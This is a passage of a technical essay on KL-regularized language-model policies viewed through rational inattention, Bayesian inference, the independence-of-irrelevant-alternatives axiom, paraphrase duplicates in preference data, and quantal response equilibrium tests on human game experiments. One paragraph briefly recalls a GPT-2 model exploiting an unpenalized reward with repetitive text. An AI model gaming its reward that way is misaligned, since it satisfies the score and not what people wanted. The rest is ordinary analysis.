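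$$\phi(y)^{\eta}\,\bar p(y)^{1-\eta}\,e^{v(y)/\beta},$$

where φ is how often the shopper would come across each product without looking for anything in particular, such as its share of the shelf. When η = 0, only the circumstances are costly to learn, and the formula is Matějka and McKay's. When η = 1, it is the KL-regularized optimum with φ as the reference. Shoppers with η above zero sometimes end up with a product that is worse in every respect, but not knowingly: they have not paid to find out exactly what they are picking.

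Priors can also build up from experience. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) fits a model to Sydney housing data. In the model, buyers and sellers fall back on their prior when information is too hard to acquire, and each period's decisions can become the prior for the next.

Rational inattention describes language models less well than the formula implies. In that theory, the prior is the same in every situation, and the chooser is penalized for learning which situation it faces. A language model's reference policy already depends on the prompt, so the KL penalty applies only to answering differently from the reference, not to reading the prompt.

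### The policy as a posterior

Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the KL-regularized optimum has this form, with π_ref as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. To take this literally, subtract a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero, which does not change the optimum. Then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be the probability of some event O given answer y. Bayes' rule gives

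$$P(y|O)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Acceptance in the sampling procedure above is such an event. The optimal policy is the distribution of answers given that the sampler has accepted them.

Sometimes the event has an ordinary meaning. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If a reader would find text A inoffensive with probability 90% and text B with probability 50%, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 1.8. At β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of $1.8^{10}$ (about 357), as if ten independent readers had all found the text inoffensive. Learned rewards usually aren't log probabilities of any event, so Fan (2026) calls $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

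Training then becomes a form of inference. By the earlier identity J(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π*), maximizing the objective means finding the policy closest to the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) explains that this is what statisticians call variational inference. A posterior is spread out because the evidence leaves several possibilities open, so the randomness in an answer drawn from it reflects that uncertainty, not a failed attempt to pick the most probable answer.

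This reading applies to the optimum, and Fan does not claim that practical algorithms reach it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that developers can limit drift without an explicit penalty by stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. The proof that training converges to a Bayesian posterior probably does not apply to early stopping.

### Is the policy a noisy rational chooser?

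When we call a KL-regularized policy a noisy rational chooser, we assume that it has a utility, that its departures from the utility-maximizing choice are errors, that errors that lose more utility are rarer, and that the noise reflects some limit of the agent. Some of these assumptions hold better than others.

Any policy that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference is the KL-regularized optimum for some reward, namely β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Ortega and Lee likewise note that one can construct an objective for any policy, so "optimal" has meaning only relative to an objective. The assumption that a policy maximizes a utility therefore has content only if we know the reward independently. Developers do, because they specify or train it before they train the policy. But the formula doesn't make this reward the policy's own preference in any richer sense. When a coding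 error at OpenAI reversed the reward's sign, the formula applied just as well to a "utility" that was the opposite of what the labelers wanted.

Whether departures from the maximum are errors depends on the standard. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the policy's average reward is 1.06, which is 0.94 less than it would get by always giving answer 3. But the policy maximizes the penalized objective, and always giving answer 3 would do worse by that standard. A third standard is what people want, and the highest-scoring answer can fail it badly. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues rewarded without a penalty got high scores for "easily easily easily", and by this third standard a policy that passes up such answers is not making a mistake.

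Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that variety matters even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should preserve a range of good texts, not only the single best. But a developer who wants variety could reward it directly, and a system that has to pick one action may have little use for it. For such a system, the randomness is a safeguard against a bad reward, and there would be less reason to keep it as the reward improved.

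The assumption that worse errors are rarer holds for the plain logit rule but not in general once there is a prior, because a reference that strongly favors a worse answer can keep it more likely than a better one. Worse errors are rarer only relative to the reference. In the three-answer example, where answer 1 has the lowest reward and answer 3 the highest, the policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 at 0.46, 1.26 and 3.4 times their reference rates. Raising an answer's reward also always makes it more likely. But the usual definition of quantal response requires choosing better options more often, and the policy meets that condition only if we count β ln π_ref(y) as part of the payoff.

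The last assumption, that the noise reflects a limit of the agent, fits worst. A person has to work harder or longer to answer more precisely, but a trained model generates each token in one pass through the network, whether β was high or low during training. Soft Best-of-N can produce nearly the same distribution, but it takes more computation per answer because the model has to write all the candidates. So we can't tell from the choice probabilities alone whether a system uses extra computation for precision each time it answers.

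*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. So if β reflects any limit, it is a limit of the developers' knowledge. Real networks also have limits, including finite capacity and imperfect training, but these would remain if β were zero.

### Same choices, different causes

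The main objection to calling a KL-regularized policy a noisy reward maximizer is that the label mistakes a design choice for a defect. At its optimum, the policy maximizes the objective it was given, and its choices are random because a developer specified that randomness.

However, exact optimality alone does not distinguish the model from people. Mattsson and Weibull's decision maker is exactly optimal once effort counts as a cost, and so is Matějka and McKay's traveler. The accounts also predict the same choices when options and payoffs are fixed. Fosgerau and colleagues extend this match beyond the logit rule by constructing, for any random utility model with additive hidden payoffs, an information cost that yields the same choice probabilities. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) caution that these costs do not always make sense as costs of information,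 since under them a more informative investigation need not cost more. Still, anyone who only wants to predict choices in a fixed setting can use the formula without deciding what causes the noise.

The cause starts to matter when the setting changes. In the table, "sharper" means that choices concentrate more on the options with higher payoffs.

| | Every payoff doubles | More time to decide | One situation becomes more common |
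|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden payoffs | Sharper, unless the hidden payoffs double too | No change | No change |
| Control costs | Sharper | Sharper only if care becomes easier | No change if the default stays the same |
| Sampling from a prior | Sharper but slower | Sharper if the chooser becomes pickier | No change if the prior stays the same |
| Rational inattention | Sharper at a fixed price of information; no change with a fixed amount | Sharper if information becomes cheaper | Choices can change in every situation |
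| KL-regularized policy, retrained | Sharper with a fixed β; no change with a fixed divergence | No change | No change at the optimum |

If β is fixed, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as halving β, so a chooser who samples from a prior would need almost twice as many draws in the three-answer example. But someone who can process only a fixed amount of information would behave as before. The same difference arises in training, where either β or the divergence can be fixed. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to hit a target divergence, so doubling the reward would have doubled β and left the optimal policy unchanged.

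People seem to fall somewhere between facing a fixed price for information and having a fixed amount of it. According to Bloedel and colleagues, subjects in perceptual experiments often respond less to higher rewards than the standard model of rational inattention predicts. A β estimated from people at one level of stakes may therefore be wrong at another. People can also react to higher stakes in their next choice, whereas doubling the reward model's scores has no effect on a language model until someone trains it again.

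A chooser who samples benefits from extra time only by using it to reject more candidates. Soft Best-of-N has separate settings for the number of candidates, N, and for how selective the choice is, β. Raising N brings the results closer to the optimum for the current β, but the developer has to lower β to make them sharper than that optimum.

The clearest way to distinguish rational inattention from the other accounts is to change how often situations occur. If the bus in the traveler example, with β = 0.5, is fast 60% of the time instead of 50%, the traveler takes it more often overall, which raises its prior from 19% to 43%. On a day when the bus is fast, the probability of taking it rises from 33% to 60%, although the payoffs that day are unchanged. A KL-regularized optimum has no such link between situations, because each prompt is a separate problem with a fixed reference. In practice,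 a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it mostly on one kind of question may well change its answers to others, but the formula does not predict how.

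## The axiom behind the logit form, and similar options

Under the logit rule, adding or removing an option never changes the relative odds of the others. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), comes close to defining the rule. IIA leads to bad predictions when some options are near-copies of others, which is a constant problem for language models because they can word almost any answer in many ways.

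### From IIA to the exponential

Let P(x|A) be the probability of choosing option x from menu A. IIA requires

$$\frac{P(x|A)}{P(y|A)}=\frac{P(x|B)}{P(y|B)}$$

for any two menus A and B that both contain x and y. The logit rule satisfies this because the two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels and leaves odds of $e^{\lambda(u_x-u_y)}$.

Sensible choosers can violate IIA. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the example of an agent that is unsure what its options are worth. Option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, all with equal chances. The agent draws a guess for each option and takes the highest, so it picks a over b with odds of 3 to 1. If an option that is always worth 3 is added, the odds fall to 2 to 1, because the agent now picks the new option in one of the cases where it used to pick a.

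IIA alone does not produce the exponential. The older rule that gives each option its share of the total payoff also satisfies it, with odds of $u_x/u_y$. The exponential requires a further assumption, that the odds depend only on the payoff difference d, through the same function ψ(d) for every pair. Now take three options, where a pays $d_1$ more than b and b pays $d_2$ more than c. The odds of a against c must equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so

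$$\psi(d_1+d_2)=\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2).$$

In Luce's argument, if a difference of 1 gives odds of k, a difference of 2 must give k² and a difference of one half must give √k. Better options must also be more likely, so ψ is increasing, and the only increasing functions that satisfy the equation are $\psi(d)=e^{\lambda d}$ with $\lambda > 0$.

With only two options, there is no third to complete the chain. The odds of b against a must be the inverse of the odds of a against b, and many curves meet that condition, including one based on Thurstone's bell curve. Suppose that curve gives odds of 5.3 to 1 for a payoff difference of 1. For a difference of 2, it gives 43 to 1, but the chain would require 5.3², or 28 to 1. The curve is therefore a valid rule for pairs, but it cannot satisfy both assumptions on a menu of three. As Pitis notes, IIA therefore does not justify the Bradley-Terry model when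 people only compare answers in pairs.

### What Pitis's theorem adds

Luce's argument covers how an agent chooses. Pitis also asks how the agent should value having the choice, because training with an entropy bonus conflicts with expected utility theory. (Entropy is the average of −ln π(y), which is larger when choices are more spread out.) In expected utility theory, a coin flip between two options each worth 5 is worth 5. With an entropy bonus and β = 1, choosing between them with equal probability is worth 5 + ln 2, or about 5.69.

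Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the usual expected-utility axioms only to randomness that comes from the environment. Four further conditions govern the agent's own choices:

- **Policy IIA:** the odds of two actions depend only on the difference in their payoffs.
- **Policy monotonicity:** better actions are more likely.
- **Value IIA:** an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
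- **Value monotonicity:** improving an action never makes the menu worse.

With three or more actions, these axioms imply the logit rule, an entropy bonus weighted by β, and the soft Bellman recursion, but they do not determine the value of β.

The two policy conditions are enough for the logit rule. The bonus comes from Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption that much of the result depends on. Without it, an agent could choose by the logit rule and still value a menu at its average payoff. Value IIA rules this out. If ten options each have a payoff of 5, removing one leaves the average at 5, and so does removing one of two, even though the removed option had a probability of 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

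Pitis shows that, given the other axioms, one could replace the two value conditions with the assumption that the agent maximizes average payoff minus a separate penalty for each probability. This assumption is close to assuming the bonus, and Pitis grants that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable. So the theorem is a weak argument that a rational agent should want entropy. It is more useful as a precise statement of what a developer accepts by adding the bonus.

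For a policy with a reference, Pitis gives a generalized form of IIA:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}+\ln\frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)}.$$

The odds now depend on the reference as well as the rewards, but still not on the other answers available.

The value conditions carry over only if β ln π_ref(y) counts as part of the payoff. In the earlier three-answer example at β = 1, the best score is 0.77. If a hugely negative reward rules out answer 1, the best score falls from 0.77 to 0.44, a drop of 0.33, and Value IIA correctly gives answer 1's original probability as $1-e^{-0.33}$, or 28%. But if the developer deletes answer 1 from the reference and rescales the rest, the best score rises to 1.36. The policy is the same in both cases, but the scores differ because the first includes a penalty for avoiding an answer that the reference gives 60% of the time.

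### Buses and paraphrases

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to IIA in 1960. In the version in *Debreu's choice model*, a traveler chooses between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus is added that is identical except for its color. If the traveler was equally likely to take the car or the blue bus, the red bus should draw only from the blue bus, so the new probabilities should be one half for the car and one quarter for each bus. The logit rule instead gives each option a probability of one third.

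The logit rule fails here because it treats hidden payoffs as independent, but whatever makes someone like the blue bus today also makes them like the red one. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) warns that the logit rule cannot correctly predict choices from a changed menu when hidden payoffs are correlated.

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) shows that duplicate options can reverse a ranking. Suppose a traveler choosing between a train and any one bus takes the bus 60% of the time, and doesn't care about the bus's color. If the train is offered with three buses that differ only in color, the traveler takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%, so the train is now chosen more often than any single bus.

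Pitis applies the objection to a language model with eleven equally good candidate answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. With a uniform reference, each answer has probability 1/11, so the paraphrases get 91% in total and the distinct answer gets 9%. This reduces variety but not reward, because all eleven are equally good. If the distinct answer is better, the policy does lose reward. When its reward is 1 higher and β = 1, the policy still gives it only 21% of the time. Its reward would have to be β ln 10 (about 2.3β) higher for it to be as likely as the ten paraphrases combined.

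### What a reference policy changes

Language models don't have uniform references, and this can remove the problem. Let G be a group of answers that all have the same reward $r_G$. Adding up their probabilities under the KL-regularized optimum gives

$$\pi^*(G)=\sum_{y\in G}\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r_G/\beta}}{Z}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(G)\,e^{r_G/\beta}}{Z},$$

where π_ref(G) is the group's total reference probability. The number of answers in the group does not appear. If the reference gives one answer a 50% chance and then splits that chance among ten paraphrases at 5% each, the group keeps the same probability under the optimal policy, and so does every other answer.

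*Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) discusses a property of the KL divergence that gives another way to see this. Choosing a group and then a member of it gives the same total divergence as choosing the member directly. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds, so choosing among them adds nothing to the penalty.

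This protection depends on the paraphrases sharing a fixed amount of reference probability. Training with only an entropy bonus doesn't provide it, because the implicit reference is uniform. A program that lists distinct candidate answers and applies the plain logit rule to their scores doesn't provide it either. A real reference model's probability for an idea also reflects how often its training text expressed it. If an idea is common in the text because it is easy to say in many ways, that advantage carries over to the policy.

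Paraphrases may also get different rewards. The group's weight is then its reference probability times the reference-weighted average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which favors groups with uneven rewards. Suppose two ideas have equal reference probability. Every wording of one has a reward of 1, while half the wordings of the other have a reward of 0 and half have 2. Both average 1, but the uneven idea gets 61% of the probability at β = 1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. This preference is desirable if the higher-scoring wordings really are better, but if the reward model is merely inconsistent about wording, the preference comes from scoring errors.

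The protection fails when someone removes options. Suppose the reference gives ten paraphrases 5% each and a distinct answer 50%, all with the same reward. A filter then blocks nine of the paraphrases, and the system resamples until it gets an answer that isn't blocked. The remaining paraphrase now has probability 0.05/0.55, or 9%, and the distinct answer has 91%. A person choosing between two ideas would have stayed at 50–50 and used the wording that was left. The reference handles copies correctly only if its probabilities already account for them, and IIA still determines how the probabilities change when the set of options does.

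### Duplicates in preference data

Duplicates cause a separate problem before policy training, when developers fit a reward model to human choices. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers a population in which 60% of people prefer one type of answer, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between answers of their preferred type. Each person chooses from three answers, two of the majority's type and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model based on the logit rule then gives the minority's answer a higher reward than each of the others, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

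At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives each type half the time, this small error makes the optimal policy give the minority's type 95% of the time. If people had compared one answer of each type, the reward for the majority's type would have been 0.41 higher than for the minority's, and the policy would have given the majority's type 98% of the time.

The error arises when the type the majority prefers makes up a larger share of the list than of the choices, as it does here (67% of the list, 60% of the choices). A model that already writes mostly well-liked answers produces such lists. Pairs avoid the problem because when both types appear, each makes up half the pair.

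Xu and colleagues also tested this with real reward models, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who picked an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on lists of one short answer and three informative ones did worse than chance. The experiment used one prompt, simulated annotators and a ratio of short to informative answers that makes the error likely, so it shows that the failure can happen in a real network but not how common it is.

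The paper suggests converting choices from longer lists into pairs, which might be more robust. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, does not help in the three-answer case. The minority's answer beats a given majority answer 40 times for every 30 times it loses, which leads to the same wrong reward. Full rankings would work, because 60% of people would rank both majority answers above the minority's answer. This matters for methods such as *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which trains language models on choices from larger sets and uses the logit rule with independent Gumbel draws for some of them.

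Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer as that answer's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings to an idea with 100. The method makes each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the preferred idea gets only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, which have more possible wordings. With pairs, DPO avoids this problem because it compares the policy's probability with the reference's, so the number of wordings cancels, as in the group formula.

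Near-copies of an answer can also distort reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. If annotators disagree, one set of rewards may not fit every comparison, and the standard estimate ranks answers by their average win rate against everything else in the dataset, so adding near-copies of an answer raises the rank of whatever usually beats it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies can substantially change the learned rewards, and they propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others.

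### Rules that relax IIA

Since IIA causes the trouble, one might look for a different penalty. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study choosers who maximize

$$\sum_y \big[u(y)\,p(y)-c(p(y))\big],$$

where c is a convex cost that is the same function for every option. The cost βp ln p gives the logit rule, and it is essentially the only one that satisfies IIA. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, place the KL-regularized policy in the wider family of perturbed utility models, with the divergence from a default policy as the cost.

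With other costs, the odds between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. Under the cost −ln p, an option with payoff 1 is 1.62 times as likely as a single rival with payoff 0, but only 1.10 times as likely as each of ten such rivals. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, the ratio is 2.72 in both cases. The logarithmic cost therefore makes choices less sensitive to payoffs when there are more options, as limited attention might in a person.

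None of these costs solves the duplicates problem. Because c is the same for every option, options with equal payoffs have equal probabilities. The car and the two buses still get one third each, and Pitis's ten paraphrases together still get 91%. These rules also rank options the same way on every menu, so they cannot reproduce the reversal between the train and the buses. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates matter in many contexts, but not all.

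A developer could also replace the KL divergence with another divergence from the reference, of the form $\sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\,f(\pi(y)/\pi_{ref}(y))$ with f convex. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the earlier derivation, shows that π(y)/π_ref(y) depends only on the reward and on a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. A group of answers with equal rewards therefore still has a probability proportional to its reference probability. So the protection against splitting comes from the reference and does not require KL. With KL, unlike the other divergences, changing the shared constant multiplies every probability by the same factor, which leaves the odds unchanged.

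Nested logit deals with similarity directly. It sorts options into groups, called nests, and allows the hidden payoffs within a nest to be correlated. The chooser picks a nest and then an option inside it. Let β be the temperature for choosing between nests and $\beta_N$, which is no larger, the temperature within nest N. The nest's value and probability are

$$V_N=\beta_N\ln\sum_{y\in N}e^{r(y)/\beta_N},\qquad P(N)\propto e^{V_N/\beta}.$$

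A nest of ten equally good paraphrases has $10^{\beta_N/\beta}$ times the weight of a single answer. If the temperatures are equal, this is the plain logit rule, and the paraphrases get 91% of the probability. Their share falls to 76% if $\beta_N$ is half of $\beta$, and approaches 50% as $\beta_N$ approaches zero. Nested logit also handles the removal of options better than plain logit. According to *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026), withdrawing an option shifts its probability mainly to others in the same nest. In the limit where $\beta_N$ is zero, blocking nine of the ten paraphrases would leave the choice at 50–50.

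Pitis suggests nested logit for preference training but describes it as an open direction. Someone would have to decide which answers to group, and Gul and colleagues argue that physical resemblance can't settle that, because what counts as a duplicate depends on the chooser. A traveler who cares about color doesn't see a red bus and a blue bus as the same option. Likewise, two wordings of a medical answer may be interchangeable to one reader but not to another, who needs the one that names the drug.

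## How well quantal response fits people and language models

Most tests of the logit rule come from games, in which each player's payoffs depend on what the others do. Applying the rule to games requires an assumption about what players expect of one another. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) assumed that players correctly anticipate how often the others make each mistake.

### From noisy choices to an equilibrium

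A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities are a quantal response to everyone else's. It is a fixed point, so if you calculate each player's expected payoffs from the probabilities and put those payoffs into the logit rule, you get the same probabilities back. As λ grows, QRE approach Nash equilibria, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others.

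The economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment in 1995 with a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins when the choices match (Up-Left or Down-Right) and Column wins otherwise, but Row's prize for Up-Left is four times the prize for Down-Right. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs as McKelvey and Palfrey converted them, in US cents at 1982 prices, with Row's payoff first.

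| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.114, 0 | 0, 1.114 |
| Down | 0, 1.114 | 0.279, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time. Row's probability must be one half because otherwise Column would always pick the same side. Row's own prizes don't affect it, so Row would still play Up half the time if Row's prize for Up-Left were 100 times larger. Real players choose Up more often when it pays more, which economists call the own-payoff effect.

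To find the QRE, let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up pays Row 1.114q on average and Down pays 0.279(1 − q), so the advantage of Up is 1.393q − 0.279. The advantage of Left for Column is 1.114(1 − 2p). The equilibrium solves both logit rules at once:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(1.393q-0.279)}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.114\lambda(1-2p)}}.$$

When λ = 1.85 and q starts at 0.5, Row responds with p = 0.68, and Column responds to that with q = 0.32. Row then moves to p = 0.58 and Column to q = 0.42. The swings shrink until p settles at 0.62 and q at 0.38.

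Noise therefore shifts choice probabilities away from the Nash equilibrium as well as scattering choices around it. The probability of Up is one half both at λ = 0 and in the Nash equilibrium, but it rises to about 62% at intermediate values of λ because Column errs toward Left often enough to make Up worthwhile.

Repeatedly updating each player's response to the other doesn't always find the equilibrium. At λ = 3.31 in this game, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the probabilities cycle. Turocy warns against this method and uses software that starts at λ = 0 and follows the equilibrium as λ rises.

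### Estimating λ

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the λ under which the observed choices would have been most probable. Suppose Row players chose Up in a share $\hat p$ of plays and Column players chose Left in a share $\hat q$. The average log-likelihood per play is

$$\ell(\lambda)=\hat p\ln p(\lambda)+(1-\hat p)\ln(1-p(\lambda))+\hat q\ln q(\lambda)+(1-\hat q)\ln(1-q(\lambda)),$$

where p(λ) and q(λ) are the QRE probabilities. The estimate is the λ that makes this as large as possible.

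Ochs's sixteen subjects kept the same role throughout and played against randomly chosen opponents. McKelvey and Palfrey divided the rounds into blocks and estimated λ for each block, and Turocy reproduced their values.

| Rounds | Up, observed | Left, observed | Estimated λ | Up, fitted | Left, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
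| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

QRE fits the third block almost perfectly. In the first block, it predicts a much stronger own-payoff effect than the players showed, but its log-likelihood per play of −1.365 is still better than −1.386 for coin flips and −1.424 for the Nash equilibrium. The best possible pair of probabilities would score −1.348.

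Turocy calculated a total log-likelihood of −2,796 for the first block, but McKelvey and Palfrey had reported −1,747. The two figures agree if the block contains 1,280 plays instead of the 2,048 Turocy entered. The number of plays doesn't affect the estimate of λ.

The λ for the last block is infinite because Row chose Up less than half the time, which no QRE of this game allows, and the Nash equilibrium was the closest point available. This is not evidence that the players had become perfectly rational, especially since the block has only four rounds. Turocy also tried a faster method, which computes each option's payoff from the observed choices and then fits the logit rule to those payoffs. It gives λ = 0 for the last block because both Row and Column players more often chose the option that earned less against their opponents' observed choices. Row players would have earned more from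 Up, and Column players more from Left.

Small samples make estimates of λ imprecise even when the model is correct. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each from a QRE with λ = 1.5. The equilibrium-based estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17. The faster method averaged 1.35 and gave the lower of the two estimates in 86% of the data sets.

### Cooperation, coordination and prices

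In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues use the same value, λ = 0.4, for two experiments by Russell Cooper and coauthors. One was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 3.5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation, because each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. QRE with λ = 0.4 predicts 22% cooperation, and subjects cooperated in 20–25% of the later rounds.

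In the other game, the battle of the sexes, players score only when they choose differently. The one who takes the favored option gets 6 and the other gets 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player takes the less favored option 25% of the time. QRE with λ = 0.4 predicts 39%, and the observed rate was 37%.

These matches are weaker evidence than they look. In a prisoner's dilemma, we can fit any cooperation rate below one half by choosing λ, so only the agreement between the two games tests the model. Goeree and colleagues warn that a precision that works in one experiment may not work in another with different subjects and payment rules.

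A pricing experiment by Monica Capra and coauthors is a harder test of QRE because λ = 0.12 had been estimated earlier from a different game, the traveler's dilemma. Two sellers each set a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper one sold one unit, and the other had to match that price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting always pays, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. QRE predicted an average price of 78 when the fraction was 0.2 and 128 when it was 0.8. The observed averages were about 69 and 121. Both predictions were too high, but QRE predicted a large difference between the treatments, where Nash equilibrium predicts none.

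### Multiplying the payoffs by four

Under the logit rule with λ fixed, larger payoffs produce sharper choices. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization, 2000). They ran eight sessions at Caltech, each with 12 students who played two of four matching pennies games. Game B multiplied Column's prizes in Game A by four, Game C multiplied both players' prizes by four, and Game D reduced Row's large prize.

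*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) lists the results by session. The table averages these across sessions and adds the λ that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber estimated for each game. λ is measured per ten cents of payoff.

| Game | Row's prizes (Up-Left, Down-Right) | Column's prize | Up | Left | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 23% | 5.38 |
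| B | 90¢, 10¢ | 40¢ | 63% | 25% | 0.75 |
| C | 360¢, 40¢ | 40¢ | 59% | 26% | 1.97 |
| D | 40¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 55% | 33% | 7.33 |

QRE fitted better than either Nash equilibrium or random play, but none of the four predicted effects of payoff size was statistically significant. The estimates of λ also differed almost tenfold between games, although the students and procedures were much the same.

Game C is Game A with every payoff multiplied by four. If λ were a fixed trait of the players, it would have stayed at Game A's 5.38. If players had responded only to the proportions between payoffs, λ would have fallen to a quarter of that, or 1.35. The estimate for Game C is 1.97, much closer to 1.35. The product of λ and the payoffs therefore rose by a factor of about 1.5, instead of the 4 that a fixed λ would give.

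The choices are less clear-cut because the observed change falls between two predictions. With λ at 5.38 in both games, QRE predicts that the share choosing Up falls from 69% in Game A to 55% in Game C. If players were completely insensitive to scale, the share would not change. The observed share fell from 64% to 59%. It ranged from 61% to 68% across the sessions of Game A and from 57% to 62% across those of Game C, so a modest effect of stakes is plausible. A KL-regularized optimum with a fixed β would show the full drop that QRE predicts.

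A cruder model, "noisy Nash", fitted three of the four games better than QRE did. It assumes that players randomize evenly some of the time and otherwise follow the Nash equilibrium. In Game A it always predicts 50% for Up, which is wrong, but it can match the observed 23% for Left exactly by assuming that players randomize evenly about a third of the time. QRE has to use one λ for both roles, and the best-fitting value predicts 69% for Up and only 11% for Left. QRE correctly predicts more than 50% for Up, but its error on Left outweighs that advantage.

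Results from the centipede game also suggest that people respond to proportions more than the logit rule allows. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. In a four-stage version described by Goeree and colleagues, the last mover gets 320 cents for taking and 160 for passing, and subjects took 75% of the time. In a six-stage version, the last mover gets 1,280 cents for taking and 640 for passing, and subjects took 85% of the time. A logit chooser with λ set to match the 75% figure would take 99% of the time in the six-stage version, because the difference in payoffs is four times as large.

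Goeree and colleagues therefore switch to a rule that makes choice probabilities proportional to payoffs raised to the power λ, so that only the ratio of payoffs matters. With λ = 1.16, the rule predicts 69% for both final choices. It also captures the rise in taking from stage to stage, from 7% to 75% in the shorter game.

### Repairs and rivals

Risk aversion could explain part of the missing stakes effect. A risk-averse person gets less than four times the utility from four times the money. In the 2002 paper, Goeree and colleagues use the utility function $x^{1-r}$, where r = 0 means indifference to risk. At their estimate of r = 0.43 for the games in the table, quadrupling a prize multiplies its utility by only 2.2. The 90-cent prize has only 3.5 times the utility of the 10-cent prize, instead of nine times, which weakens the own-payoff effect. With this adjustment, the model predicts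 almost no change between Games B and C, as observed.

The same researchers also tested risk aversion directly. In a new matching pennies game, each player chose between a safe option that paid 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. In any QRE with risk-neutral players, Column chooses the risky option at least half the time. Subjects did so only 35% of the time, and the safe option was the more common choice in all six sessions, so noise alone cannot explain the result. Risk aversion alone cannot explain Ochs's data either, because without noise Row's equilibrium probability stays at one half.

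Another possibility is that people differ in precision. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) developed heterogeneous QRE, in which each player has their own λ and may misjudge the precision of others. Averaging over such players can make a group look insensitive to stakes. Suppose half of a group has λ = 0.2 and half has λ = 2. When the better option pays 1 more, the group picks it 72% of the time, as if everyone had λ = 0.92. When it pays 5 more, the group picks it 87% of the time, as if everyone had λ = 0.37. The apparent λ falls, even though nobody's precision has changed, because the precise half was already choosing well and had little room to improve.

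People differed this much in at least one experiment, Goeree, Holt and Smith's (2017) study of the volunteer's dilemma, in which a group benefits if at least one member pays a cost. Volunteering rates varied between subjects about ten times as much, measured by variance, as chance would produce if everyone had the same probability of volunteering. A model that let people differ in how much they cared about others, but not in λ, came close to the observed variance, so variation between people is not always variation in precision.

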